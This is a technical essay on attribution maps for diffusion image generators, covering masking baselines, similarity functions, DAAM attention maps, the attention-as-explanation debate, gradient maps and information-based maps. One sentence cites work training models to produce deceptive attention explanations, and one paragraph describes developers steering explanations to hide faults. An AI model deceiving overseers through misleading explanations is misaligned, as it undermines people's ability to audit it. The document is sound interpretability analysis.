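Unnatural replacements can produce effects unrelated to the missing content. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes a classifier that recognizes a camel by its hump and the sand. Painting the sky one flat colour might change the classifier's answer drastically, even if the sky played no part in the original answer. Grey is no safer, because it isn't the same as "no information", as *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) points out. That paper also shows that refilling a region from a simple Gaussian model still produces unnatural images.

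Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that on inputs unlike the training data, the explanation can depend on the network's random initial weights. They propose changing the training process to address this. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) mentions a related remedy, retraining the classifier on the altered images. Retraining a large diffusion model would take a lot of compute, and the map would then explain the retrained model rather than the one people use.

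The alternative is to keep the inputs natural. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) distinguishes two ways of doing this by sampling. The first draws replacements from the data in general, ignoring the visible part of the image, so it can put a patch of sea in a meadow. The second draws only replacements that fit the visible part. This avoids such mismatches but needs a generative model, whose assumptions then affect the map.

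Ademi and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains the classifier and the data together. Their main version changes the whole portrait at once. If every blond person in the data had blue eyes, it would change hair and eyes together, and the map would highlight both, even if the classifier used only the hair. Filling in one region at a time can cause the opposite error. If a generator replaces a horse in a meadow with another horse, the output barely changes, so the horse looks unimportant even if the network relied on it. Using the diffusion model under study to fill the gap avoids the need for a second model, but the replacement then depends on the behaviour the map is supposed to explain.

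Deletion and insertion tests can't settle the dispute on their own. Ademi and colleagues ran these tests with five replacements, and each explanation method did best when the test used the replacement it was built with. Maps made with at least two replacements that have different faults, such as blur and generated content, are more informative. Both replacements are added to the clean estimate and noised again. A region that ranks high with both is less likely to do so because of the choice of replacement.

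### What to state with the map

A masking map should be reported with four settings: the fraction of elements each mask keeps, the replacement value, the denoising step and the number of masks. A DF-RISE threshold of 0 keeps half the elements, but a threshold of 1 keeps only 16%, and zeroing the rest would reduce the latent's variance to about 0.16. Readers need the number of masks to judge how much of the pattern is chance. If the replacement is random, the description should include whether each mask got a new draw. For a word map, it should specify whether the masking came before or after the text encoder. For the meadow map, this would be enough: "8-by-8 grid, half the cells kept, removed cells blurred in the clean estimate with the original noise added back, t = 400, 2,000 masks."

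## Choosing how outputs are compared

A description such as "8-by-8 grid, half the cells kept, t = 400" specifies how to alter the input. Two people could follow it exactly, get the same 2,000 outputs and still publish different maps, because each has to choose how to turn every pair of outputs into one number. The map explains only that number, so if some change in the picture doesn't affect the number, the map can't show what caused the change.

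### One dog, two changes

Suppose a generator draws a pale dog on the left side of a grey floor. With some region masked, it draws the same dog, but dark and on the right. How much the picture has changed depends on how the two outputs are compared.

SSIM, the index from which DF-RISE takes its score, has three terms. For pictures a and b with means μ, standard deviations σ and covariance σ_ab, they are:

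- luminance = (2μ_a·μ_b + C₁) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁)
- contrast = (2σ_a·σ_b + C₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂)
- structure = (σ_ab + C₃) / (σ_a·σ_b + C₃)

Luminance compares the overall brightness of the two pictures, contrast compares how strongly their values vary, and structure measures whether the same places are bright and dark in both. The "contrast" variant that Park and colleagues tested also responds to structure, so their results don't show how contrast alone would perform.

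Cosine similarity treats each picture as a long list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖·‖b‖)

To see how these measures behave, shrink the picture to a row of ten pixels. The floor is 0.5 and the pale dog covers two pixels at 0.9. Moving the dog puts it on two other pixels, and darkening it changes 0.9 to 0.1. With the constants set to zero, the comparison with the original gives:

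| Change to the dog | Mean squared pixel difference | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | 0.064 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.91 |
| Darkened | 0.128 | 0.95 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.81 |
| Moved and darkened | 0.064 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.92 |

Park and colleagues chose the structure term because structure "does not change depending on different views or colors". That is true when the whole picture becomes brighter or gains contrast, but when only the dog darkens, the structure term falls to −1, its lowest possible value, even though the dog's shape and position stay the same.

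In the last row, the picture with both changes scores closer to the original on the structure term than a picture with either change alone. Darkening the dog lowers the picture's mean brightness, so the bare floor where the pale dog stood is now brighter than average, as the pale dog was. Computing SSIM in small windows, as many programs do, would change these figures, but the term would still depend on position and colour.

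The other common measures use a trained network. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a study of how to recover the prompt behind a picture, uses two of them. LPIPS passes both pictures through an image classifier and measures the distance between their internal features at matching positions in several layers, so both moving and darkening the dog should increase the distance. CLIP similarity is the cosine between two vectors that each summarize a whole picture. It would probably stay high, since both pictures show one dog on a floor.

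Learned similarity measures are hard to interpret because no formula shows how much weight CLIP, for example, gives to the colour of a dog. *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) treats similarity functions as models that themselves need explaining. In one test with 3,000 image pairs, altering only the concepts that both images shared lowered the similarity in nearly every pair. Before masking anything, someone making an attribution map can run a simpler check by recolouring or moving the dog by hand and seeing how much each edit changes the score.

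These differences also appear in the map. If masking the sky moves the dog and masking the fence darkens the dog, a map based on pixel difference shows the fence as twice as important as the sky. One based on CLIP similarity might show almost no importance for either. A score based on the dog's horizontal position would highlight only the sky. The network did the same thing in all three cases, and each map is correct for its own score.

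A score can also start from a written question. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* trains a system called DAO to answer open-ended questions about a picture from the diffusion model's internal activations during generation. The study then traces DAO's answers back to the diffusion model components that contribute to a named visual attribute. A question such as "what colour is the dog?" leaves out the dog's position from the start. But DAO is itself a trained model, and an error in how it reads the activations would carry over into the attribution.

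### Noise estimate, implied image or finished picture

The choice of which output to compare matters as much as the formula. One can compare the noise estimates at a given step, the clean images those estimates imply, or the final images.

With the noisy latent x_t held fixed, a change in the noise estimate changes the implied clean image by √(1−ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t times as much. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, that factor is about 3.4 at t = 500 and 0.34 at t = 100. The same difference between two noise estimates therefore changes the implied image about ten times as much at t = 500, which comes earlier in generation, as at t = 100.

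Correlation makes the problem worse. Suppose masking a word of the prompt makes the network "see" a completely unrelated picture in the same noisy latent. The two implied clean images then have a correlation of 0. If the first noise estimate was perfect and all pictures have mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between the two noise estimates is

√( (1−ᾱ_t) / (1+ᾱ_t) )

The velocities that flow-matching models predict give the image much more weight. The table compares the three outputs at equal ratios of noise to image. I calculated the values from these assumptions rather than measuring them.

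| Noise level | Noise estimates | Velocities | Implied clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at t = 900 | 0.9997 | 0.49 | 0 |
| As at t = 500 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0 |
| As at t = 100 | 0.23 | −0.27 | 0 |

At t = 900, replacing the entire picture would lower the similarity of the noise estimates by 0.0003. The drop would be even smaller for real networks, because the pictures implied by their estimates at that stage are blurry and have less variance. DF-RISE scores also can't be compared between a noise-predicting model and a velocity-predicting one, because their implied pictures could change in exactly the same way and the scores could still be 0.92 and 0.30.

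Neither the noise estimate nor the implied image determines the finished picture. With 30 even steps, a change in the noise estimate at t = 500 alters the next latent by only about 0.18 times as much, and the remaining steps then amplify or remove the difference. While the image could still become either a cat or a dog, a slight change can determine which, and every later step builds on the result. Once the class is settled, even a large disturbance may not change it. For example, when Khilar restarted images whose class was already settled with fresh noise, they nearly always kept that class. The pixel distance between those finished pictures could be large even though a classifier's answer stayed the same.

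Comparing finished pictures also requires deciding how long the mask lasts. The sampler can give the network the masked latent but apply the resulting noise estimate to the original one. The hidden content is then available again at the next step, so the comparison tests whether the network needed it at that step. The sampler can instead continue from the masked latent. The content is then gone unless the network redraws it, so the comparison tests whether the rest of the generation depended on it. A region can easily matter in the second version but not in the first.

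The finished picture is the right output to compare for the question "why a dog and not a cat?", even though it requires extra passes. The implied clean image is a reasonable substitute at steps where it already shows which animal the picture will show. The noise estimate suits questions about the network's response at a single step, which few users are likely to ask.

### A network that does nothing

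A useful test of any score is to apply it to a network that returns its input unchanged. Such a network has learned nothing about pictures, so its map shouldn't reveal anything about what the network relied on.

Take a latent x whose elements have mean 0 and variance 1, keep each element with probability p, and set the rest to zero. The masked latent has variance p, and its covariance with x is also p. Without its constant, the structure term is therefore

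p / (1·√p) = √p

Masks that keep 16% of the elements score about 0.40, those that keep half score 0.71, and those that keep 90% score 0.95, whichever elements they keep. A score of 0.95 would therefore be remarkable for a mask that keeps 16% of the elements, but any mask that keeps 90% would get it.

For any single mask, √p is only an approximation. If the latent has mean zero before and after masking, the exact score is the square root of the fraction of total x² that the mask keeps, so masks that happen to keep large positive or negative values score slightly higher. With 4,096 elements and p = ½, nearly all scores would lie between 0.69 and 0.73. But given enough masks, DF-RISE's final rescaling would turn even these small differences into a high-contrast map of x².

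This map would show random specks at an early step, when x is mostly noise, but it could show recognizable shapes from the scene at a late step, when x is mostly image. A viewer could not tell from the map that the network had done nothing.

Trained networks come close to this case at high noise, where copying the input is nearly the right answer. The correlation between a perfect noise estimate and its input is √(1−ᾱ_t), or 0.96 at t = 500 and more than 0.999 at t = 900. A high structure score at these noise levels may be weak evidence of how the model handles the image.

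Comparing implied clean images doesn't remove the problem. The do-nothing network's implied image is simply x_t multiplied by a constant, which leaves the correlation at √p. Blanking the clean estimate and adding the noise back raises the do-nothing score to

√( 1 − (1−p)·ᾱ_t )

At t = 500 with half the elements masked, this value is 0.98, so even a network that ignored the picture could look very stable.

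The do-nothing network takes no computing time, so one can score its outputs with the same masks and formula as the real network's and print the two maps side by side. If they look alike, the real network's map gives little evidence about that network. Subtracting the do-nothing network's score from the real network's, mask by mask, would also remove much of the pattern that comes from the input alone.

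### Evidence from text generators

Language models also return outputs with no single number attached, and researchers have compared ways of producing one. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, which removes parts of a document and measures how the model's summary or answer changes. The researchers tested six functions that turn text into a number, which they call "scalarizers".

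One of the six measures, Log Prob, keeps the original output fixed and measures its probability under the model after the change to the document. The other five compare the original output with a new text that the model generates after the change. Sim is the cosine between embeddings of the two texts, and BERTScore matches them word by word. BART and SUMM use a helper language model to estimate how likely the original text is, given the new one. Log NLI uses another model to estimate whether one text implies the other.

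Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed attributions with every scalarizer and measured how similarly the attributions ranked the parts of the document. A rank correlation of 1 means that two scalarizers gave the same order. The first column covers DistilBART's summaries of 1,000 news articles, and the second covers Flan-T5-Large's answers to questions about 1,000 passages.

| Scalarizers compared | Summaries | Answers |
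|---|---|---|
| Log Prob with each of the others | 0.43 to 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.47 |
| BERTScore with Sim | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore with SUMM | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| BART with SUMM | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Lowest value without Log Prob | 0.68 | 0.77 |

The scalarizers that compare finished texts mostly produce similar rankings, but using the probability of the original text instead changes the ranking considerably. The results in the two columns also come from different attribution algorithms, so the gap between them may not be due to the task alone.

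The researchers tested each attribution by removing the parts it ranked highest and measuring the change in the output. An attribution generally did best when the test used the scalarizer that had produced it. Log Prob did well under all the tests, and the researchers recommend it where the model's probabilities are available. The attribution method also mattered, since an attribution built with BERTScore and tested with Log Prob could still beat PartitionSHAP, an older method that had used log probabilities throughout.

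In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company, 57% thought the BERTScore scalarizer explained the model's summary better, and 35% chose Log Prob. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that access to the text alone may sometimes be as good as access to the probabilities. The survey only weakly supports this because, as they acknowledge, it measured how faithful the explanations seemed rather than how faithful they were.

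Rescaling the scores can also change which region ranks first, even when it preserves the order of the individual scores. Suppose region A appears in two masks that score 0.9 and 0.1, and region B in two masks that both score 0.55. B has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.50. If all the scores are squared, A has the higher average, 0.41 to 0.30. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use log probabilities rather than probabilities partly because log probabilities tend to respond more linearly to the input, which suits a method that fits a linear model.

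*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, a method that measures how removing one step of a language model's written reasoning affects the probability of a later step. An earlier method, Thought Anchors, uses KL divergence to measure how much the probabilities of all possible next words shift. If the model gives "dog" 0.6, "cat" 0.3 and "wolf" 0.1, and a change to the input swaps the figures for "cat" and "wolf", the log probability of "dog" stays the same but the KL divergence is 0.22. AttriCoT explains why the model wrote "dog", while Thought Anchors explains any change in what it might have written. The same distinction applies to diffusion models, where comparing entire noise estimates, as DF-RISE does, is closer to the approach of Thought Anchors.

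In a diffusion model, the closest counterpart to Log Prob is the altered network's error in predicting noise added to the original picture. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which looks for the training images that influenced a generated picture, retrains the model without the images that a method ranks highest. It then measures how much the error on the original picture rises and how far a newly generated picture deviates from the original. However, the study attributes outputs to training images and does not produce heat maps over the input.

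Some work on training data also uses similarity without a second run. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) describes simple methods that score each training image by its cosine similarity to the generated picture, in raw pixels or in CLIP's embedding. *GUDA* (2026) points out that this measures association, not what would happen if the data were removed. In its experiments, CLIP similarity could rank groups of training images competitively but was usually worse at identifying the most important group. For the same reason, a map that marks the parts of a latent most similar to the finished dog wouldn't show that the network relied on them.

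A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that vary only the similarity function for heat maps of image generators. The closest evidence is still Park and colleagues' comparison of variants, which shows an unexplained gap between two nearly identical formulas. It is therefore unclear how strongly real diffusion maps depend on this choice, though the text results suggest the effect could be large.

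### Matching the question without picking the answer

The case for matching the comparison function to the user's question is that no function is neutral. Even pixel difference, which may look objective, suits some questions better than others, as the example of the singing doctor showed.

This freedom could let an analyst choose the map. Similarity functions run on saved outputs, so an analyst could try twenty of them with almost no extra computing time and publish the map that highlights the expected object. A company could use the same method to hide a fault. If masking the stage turned a male doctor into a woman, the CLIP similarity score might barely change, and a map built on it would show the stage as unimportant. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that developers can steer explanations to conceal unwanted behaviour. They suggest that explanations be computed by a separate party, which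 would choose its own altered inputs and be allowed many model runs.

I think the question should determine which function is used to compare outputs, provided that the analyst writes down the question, the output and the function before seeing any map. Trying many functions is easy, so an analyst can search for a flattering one, but can also report several. Their maps should agree when the functions measure the same outcome. If two classifiers that both distinguish men from women produce different maps, neither map is reliable yet. Maps for a gender score and a position score can differ without contradiction because the scores measure different things.

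## Reading a map from attention and gradients

Attention and gradient maps don't require an altered run, so they don't need a similarity function. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) chose attention in *What the DAAM* partly because the alternatives were impractical. In their pilot experiments, even minor changes to the input produced very different images, and gradients would have required a backward pass for every pixel through every denoising step.

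### How DAAM builds a map

DAAM makes one map per prompt word. Stable Diffusion has cross-attention layers at several resolutions, and each layer runs several copies of the attention calculation in parallel, known as heads. The method has four steps:

1. Generate the picture as usual, and record how much weight every image location gives to every word, in each head of each layer at each denoising step. For "horse", this yields a large stack of small grids.
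2. Enlarge each grid to the size of the picture with smooth interpolation.
3. Add up the enlarged grids F̃: D[x, y] = Σ F̃[x, y], summed over all steps, layers and heads.
4. For a yes-or-no outline, keep the pixels where D is at least a fraction τ of its highest value.

A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, because the layer multiplies each weight by the word's value vector. Suppose a location gives "horse" a weight of 0.7 and "meadow" 0.3, but their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2, respectively. "Horse" then contributes a vector of length 0.07 and "meadow" one of length 0.6, yet DAAM would assign the location mainly to "horse".

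The scale can also mislead because step 4 compares each pixel only with the highest value for the same word. The map for a comma can therefore look as vivid as the map for "horse". Tang and colleagues note that this happened in one of their figures, where the comma's attention was weak in absolute terms.

### What the validation measured

Tang and colleagues generated 200 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0, half from ordinary photo captions and half from captions with randomly swapped nouns. Two annotators outlined the objects by hand. The score is the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the map and the hand-drawn outline divided by the total area the two cover together. The table gives averages in percent, first for the 80 object classes of the COCO collection and then for all countable nouns.

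| Method | Captions, 80 classes | Captions, all nouns | Swapped nouns, 80 classes | Swapped nouns, all nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAAM, τ = 0.3 | 64.7 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.4 | 64.8 | 60.7 | 60.8 | 58.3 |
| DAAM, τ = 0.5 | 59.0 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 52.5 |
| CLIPSeg (learned from labelled outlines) | 78.6 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 70.9 |
| STEGO (learned without them) | 35.8 | 53.6 | 42.9 | 54.5 |
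| Marking the whole picture | 20.4 | 21.1 | 19.5 | 19.3 |

The paper's headline range of 58.9 to 64.8 comes from using the best threshold in each column. The maps clearly locate objects, even in scenes that are unlikely to be in the model's training data.

Nobody can outline "quickly" or "blue" in the same way, so for other words Tang and colleagues asked people to rate the maps. They sampled 2,800 pairs of a word and a prompt, and three raters scored each map from 1 ("bad") to 5 ("excellent"). After they dropped words that raters found too abstract, such as "the", the average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2. Adjectives, verbs and nouns scored near "good", while numerals and adverbs scored nearer "fair". The researchers concede that a map for "quickly" might serve equally well for "running", and they say the test was meant to show plausibility.

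Neither test shows what caused the picture. If the grass led the network to draw a horse, the locations inside the horse could still give most of their weight to the word "horse", and the map would outline the animal. In the picture of the singing doctor, the map for "doctor" would cover the doctor whether the model had drawn a man or a woman, so it can't explain why the model drew one rather than the other.

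A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to a causal test. Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and found that the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel. They then changed the adjective to "metallic" and "wooden" while holding all the attention weights at their values for "rusty". The shed changed too, becoming grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". This supports the broad map, because the adjective did affect the background. But the attention weights don't capture the adjective's whole effect. They were identical for all three adjectives, so a DAAM map would have been too, and the difference between the sheds must have come from the value vectors. The paper shows only three prompts of this kind.

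### Adding up the weights involves choices

DAAM adds up 3,840 grids per word for a model with 128 heads, such as the first version of Stable Diffusion, run for 30 steps. Anyone using this kind of map has to choose how to combine the grids, instead of choosing regions, masks and replacement values.

The first choice is how much weight to give layers of different resolutions. If a layer has 8 by 8 positions and the picture has 512 by 512 pixels, each value covers 64 by 64 pixels. Giving more weight to such low-resolution layers makes the map smoother and less precise, as a coarser masking grid would.

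Summing the maps over all steps also hides how they change over time. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* recorded DAAM maps separately at each of 30 steps, for 60 prompts with 16 seeds each. In its main example, a bird on a branch, the maps changed a great deal between neighbouring early steps and little between late ones. Tang and colleagues kept all steps and layers because leaving any out made the maps match object outlines less well. That is a good reason if the goal is to find objects, but the best steps for explaining why the model drew a horse and not a dog may be early ones with poor outlines.

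With newer models, the map also depends on how the attention is normalized. In a model that processes words and image positions together, each location divides its attention among all of them. Suppose location A gives "horse" 0.04 and all the words together 0.05, while location B gives "horse" 0.06 and all the words together 0.30. B is brighter in a map of the raw weights, but A is brighter, at 0.80 to 0.20, if each weight is divided by the location's total attention to words.

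Averaging over locations can hide a detail that the model did use. *I2AM* (Park and Jang, 2025) maps attention in image-to-image models, which generate a picture from a reference picture. In a virtual try-on, the overall map of the reference shirt suggested that the model had ignored the logo, but a map for the single patch where the logo appeared showed that this patch had used the logo. I2AM also makes maps in the opposite direction, with the reference patches attending to the generated picture. In ordinary cross-attention the generated picture attends to the reference, so the reversed weights describe how patches match, but the network did not apply them.

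### Averaging only the relevant heads

Park, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, tested whether averaging only the heads most relevant to a concept gives a better map. Their method scores heads using a list of 34 concepts, such as animals and electronics, with ten example words for each. While the model generates random pictures, the method picks one word per concept and checks which of these words each head attends to most. The head then gets a point for that word's concept. After many pictures, the heads with the most points for "Animals" count as the most relevant to animals.

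The test used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 100 pictures from the prompt "photo of a" followed by one of ten animals, with ten seeds per animal. The segmentation model Grounded-SAM supplied the reference outlines. The table gives the average intersection over union, this time as a fraction.

| Heads averaged | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.4 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.7490 | 0.7540 | 0.6261 |
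| 20 most relevant | 0.7436 | 0.7001 | 0.5386 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.7698 | 0.7765 | 0.6785 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.7669 | 0.7412 | 0.6315 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.6654 | 0.6172 | 0.4649 |

With 30 heads, the method beats DAAM by about 0.02 at the threshold where both do best. At that threshold it scores below DAAM with 20 or 40 heads, and Park, Ko and colleagues chose 30 because it scored highest on these same pictures. Without error bars or a second set of pictures, the advantage over DAAM could be due to chance. The gap between the most and least relevant heads is much larger and gives better evidence that heads specialize.

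In their most interesting example, the model failed by drawing both an animal and a computer mouse for the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk". For the word "mouse", the animal heads highlighted the animal, the electronics heads highlighted the device, and DAAM highlighted both. Someone who wants to know how the animal got into the picture would find the animal heads' map the most useful. But the study doesn't turn the animal heads off, so it doesn't show that the animal would disappear without them.

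### Can attention explain an output?

Researchers who study language models have argued since 2019 about whether attention explains a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. They tested networks that read a text in both directions and then use attention to combine the results into an answer.

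Neither expectation held up well. For movie reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with a gradient measure and 0.30 with the effect of removing each word. In one negative review, the network attended strongly to "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that moved the emphasis to different words, including "was", but left the network's output at 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

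*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the evidence about weak correlations but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce the new weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention can be one explanation without being the only one.

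Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested what happens when the network is forced to attend equally to every word. For two sets of news articles, this barely lowered its score (from 0.964 to 0.960 in one of them), so attention there could hardly explain anything. For other datasets, they trained an "adversary", a complete network that gives similar answers with attention as different as possible. They found such networks, but the attention differed less from the original than Jain and Wallace's overwritten weights did. They then gave various sets of attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. The table shows its F1 score, where 1 is perfect.

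| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network most in three of the four cases and tied with the adversary's in the fourth, so they contained information about which words matter. As Chaszczewicz summarizes it, attention isn't the "one true, faithful interpretation", but the experiments don't show that it explains nothing.

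The argument from alternative weights probably applies less to image generators. A long movie review has 179 tokens on average, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so many sets of weights can give the same answer. A denoising network returns thousands of numbers per step, and changing its attention without changing any of them should be much harder. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial method failed to produce different attention for question answering or inference, although it worked for classification. The shed experiment also relied on reused attention weights keeping a scene's layout in place, so the weights do affect the picture.

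A single decision, such as "horse rather than dog", is again one number, and it doesn't determine the attention pattern, since many patterns could produce a horse.

The problem of mixed words carries over more directly. In Jain and Wallace's networks, the vector at "was" also contains information about the words around it, so attending to "was" can mean using "waste". Attention agreed much better with the gradient measure (0.65 for movie reviews) in a simpler network that kept the words separate. A diffusion model's text encoder also mixes words, as with "Gate" and the Golden Gate Bridge. A DAAM map for "Bridge" shows where the image attended to that token, which may not be where the idea of a bridge had an effect.

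Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence is also hard to apply to diffusion models, because their networks had a single attention layer close to the output. In a diffusion model, later layers and steps can amplify or cancel any one head's contribution. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) conclude from the debate that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers should then test by changing the model, for instance by removing heads.

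A model can even be trained to produce misleading attention maps. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) trained text models to shift attention away from words they weren't supposed to use, and people found the resulting maps believable.

### Predicting quality from early attention

Early attention contains some information about the finished picture. In *Diffusion Probe*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a generator's attention maps after a few steps, how a separate model, ImageReward, would score the final image. They trained it on 15,000 prompts and tested it on 5,000 others. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores.

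| Step (of 25) | SDXL | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Cui and colleagues claim correlations above 0.8 in their list of contributions, but the highest value in this table is 0.79. They also selected test images to cover a wide range of quality, which tends to raise correlations above what a user would see with ordinary prompts. Still, the predictions are useful. Choosing the most promising of ten seeds took about 43 seconds, compared with 147 for generating all ten pictures, and raised SDXL's average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82.

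When an object was missing or distorted in the final picture, the early attention map for its word was often scattered. In one example, the attention for "bird" was spread over the image, and the finished bird looked poor. The scattered attention may have ruined the bird, but there are at least two other explanations. A prompt with many objects could scatter the attention and independently lower the quality. The scattered attention could also be a symptom of the bird failing to form. Each location's query comes from the developing image, so if no bird is forming anywhere, no location is likely to attend strongly to "bird".

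Relying on an attribution map requires knowing which explanation is right, though choosing among seeds doesn't, because attention can predict a good image without causing it. Cui and colleagues left the generation process unchanged, so their results can't settle the question. Settling it would require concentrating the attention for "bird" during generation, with the same prompt and seed, and checking whether the bird improved.

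The same question applies to Tang and colleagues' results. They generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 72 to 78% of the pictures when the two words' maps overlapped little, but in only 10 to 36% when they overlapped a lot. The overlap may have made the model merge the animals. It may also be a result of the failure, because if the model draws only a giraffe, both words' maps may end up covering it.

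### Gradient maps for models that write by denoising

Some language models also generate by denoising. They start with an answer made of blanks and fill in many words at once over several steps. *Diffusion-CAM* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains models of this kind that answer questions about a picture. Its maps cover the input picture, and its target is the total score of selected words in the answer. This target has a clearer meaning than DF-CAM's target, which is the sum of a noise estimate.

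Ordinary gradient maps are designed for models that write one word after another, so that each word's score can be traced back to the image features along one path. A denoising model does not write in such a sequence, and at some steps its internal state no longer contains all the image tokens. In LaViDa, the model used in the experiments, only the first step has them all. Diffusion-CAM therefore finds a step that has all the image tokens, computes the gradient of the final answer's score with respect to the features there, and combines the features as Grad-CAM does.

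The resulting map is noisy, and Zuo and colleagues apply four corrections:

- A filter sorts the values in a small window and favours the middle ones, which removes isolated spikes.
- A cutoff, usually somewhere between the 75th and 90th percentile, protects the brightest areas while the method smooths the rest.
- A second cutoff separates the presumed background and darkens it by up to half.
- The last correction subtracts activation linked to repeated words such as "a" and "the", along with unusually bright spots.

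The last one assumes that people rarely repeat meaningful nouns, so repeated words are probably grammatical filler. The paper calls it "causal debiasing", although it doesn't involve changing an input and running the model again.

The subtitle promises "faithful" explanations. To support this, Zuo and colleagues measure how well the bright area overlaps a human-drawn object mask, how much brighter the map is inside the mask than outside, and what share of its total brightness falls inside. On the COCO pictures, the results were:

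| Method | Overlap (%) | Brightness inside / outside | Share inside (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 19.93 | 2.04 | 41.91 |
| LLaVA-CAM (made for word-by-word models) | 20.02 | 2.18 | 41.22 |
| Diffusion-CAM without corrections | 20.12 | 2.19 | 41.42 |
| Diffusion-CAM | 30.10 | 2.58 | 51.41 |

Without its corrections, Diffusion-CAM is hardly better than the older methods, so almost all the improvement comes from processing the finished map. The first three corrections work mainly on the map's own brightness values and would also tidy a map unrelated to the answer. This tidying improves the scores because darkening dim areas raises the contrast whenever those areas lie mostly outside the object.

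The overlap score is also lenient. As written, the formula compares the map with every class of object in the picture and keeps the best match. If the answer mentions a dog and the map highlights a sofa, the map can still score well. The results support the claim that Diffusion-CAM produces cleaner maps that match objects better, but they don't test whether the model used those objects to write its answer.

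## Reading a map from denoising error

Denoising error provides a more useful total to explain than the total attention that the values in a DAAM map add up to. To measure a prompt's effect on this error, one adds known noise to a finished picture and has the network estimate that noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it. If the prompt fits the picture, the estimate with the prompt should be closer to the true noise. Squared error is a sum over pixels, so the improvement is too, and a map can show each pixel's share.

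### Information per pixel

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, define the information that a prompt y carries about pixel j of a picture x as

i_j = ½ ∫ E[ (ε − ε̂(x_α))_j² − (ε − ε̂(x_α|y))_j² ] dα

E averages over random draws of the noise ε. The integral sums over noise levels, and α is the logarithm of the ratio of the image's variance to the noise's. Summing the values at all pixels gives log p(x|y) − log p(x), the logarithm of how many times more probable the image is with the prompt than without it.

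In this example, the prompt is "a horse" and the picture has only four pixels. The table gives invented squared errors, averaged over many noise draws. Each of the two noise levels represents an interval of α of width 2. That width cancels the ½, so a pixel's information is the sum of its two improvements.

| Pixel | High noise, no prompt | High noise, prompt | Low noise, no prompt | Low noise, prompt | Information |
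|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse's head | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Horse's body | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Grass | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Whole picture | 0.33 | 0.26 | 1.70 | 1.61 | 0.16 |

The total of 0.16 means the picture is about 1.17 times as probable with the prompt as without it. The sky has a negative share because the prompt made the noise estimate worse there.

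The link between error and probability is exact only for the best possible denoiser. A trained network comes close at best, and Kong and colleagues can't guarantee that their estimate is either an upper or a lower bound.

Their heat maps also use a different version of the formula, which compares the two estimates with each other instead of with the true noise:

i_j = ½ ∫ E[ (ε̂(x_α) − ε̂(x_α|y))_j² ] dα

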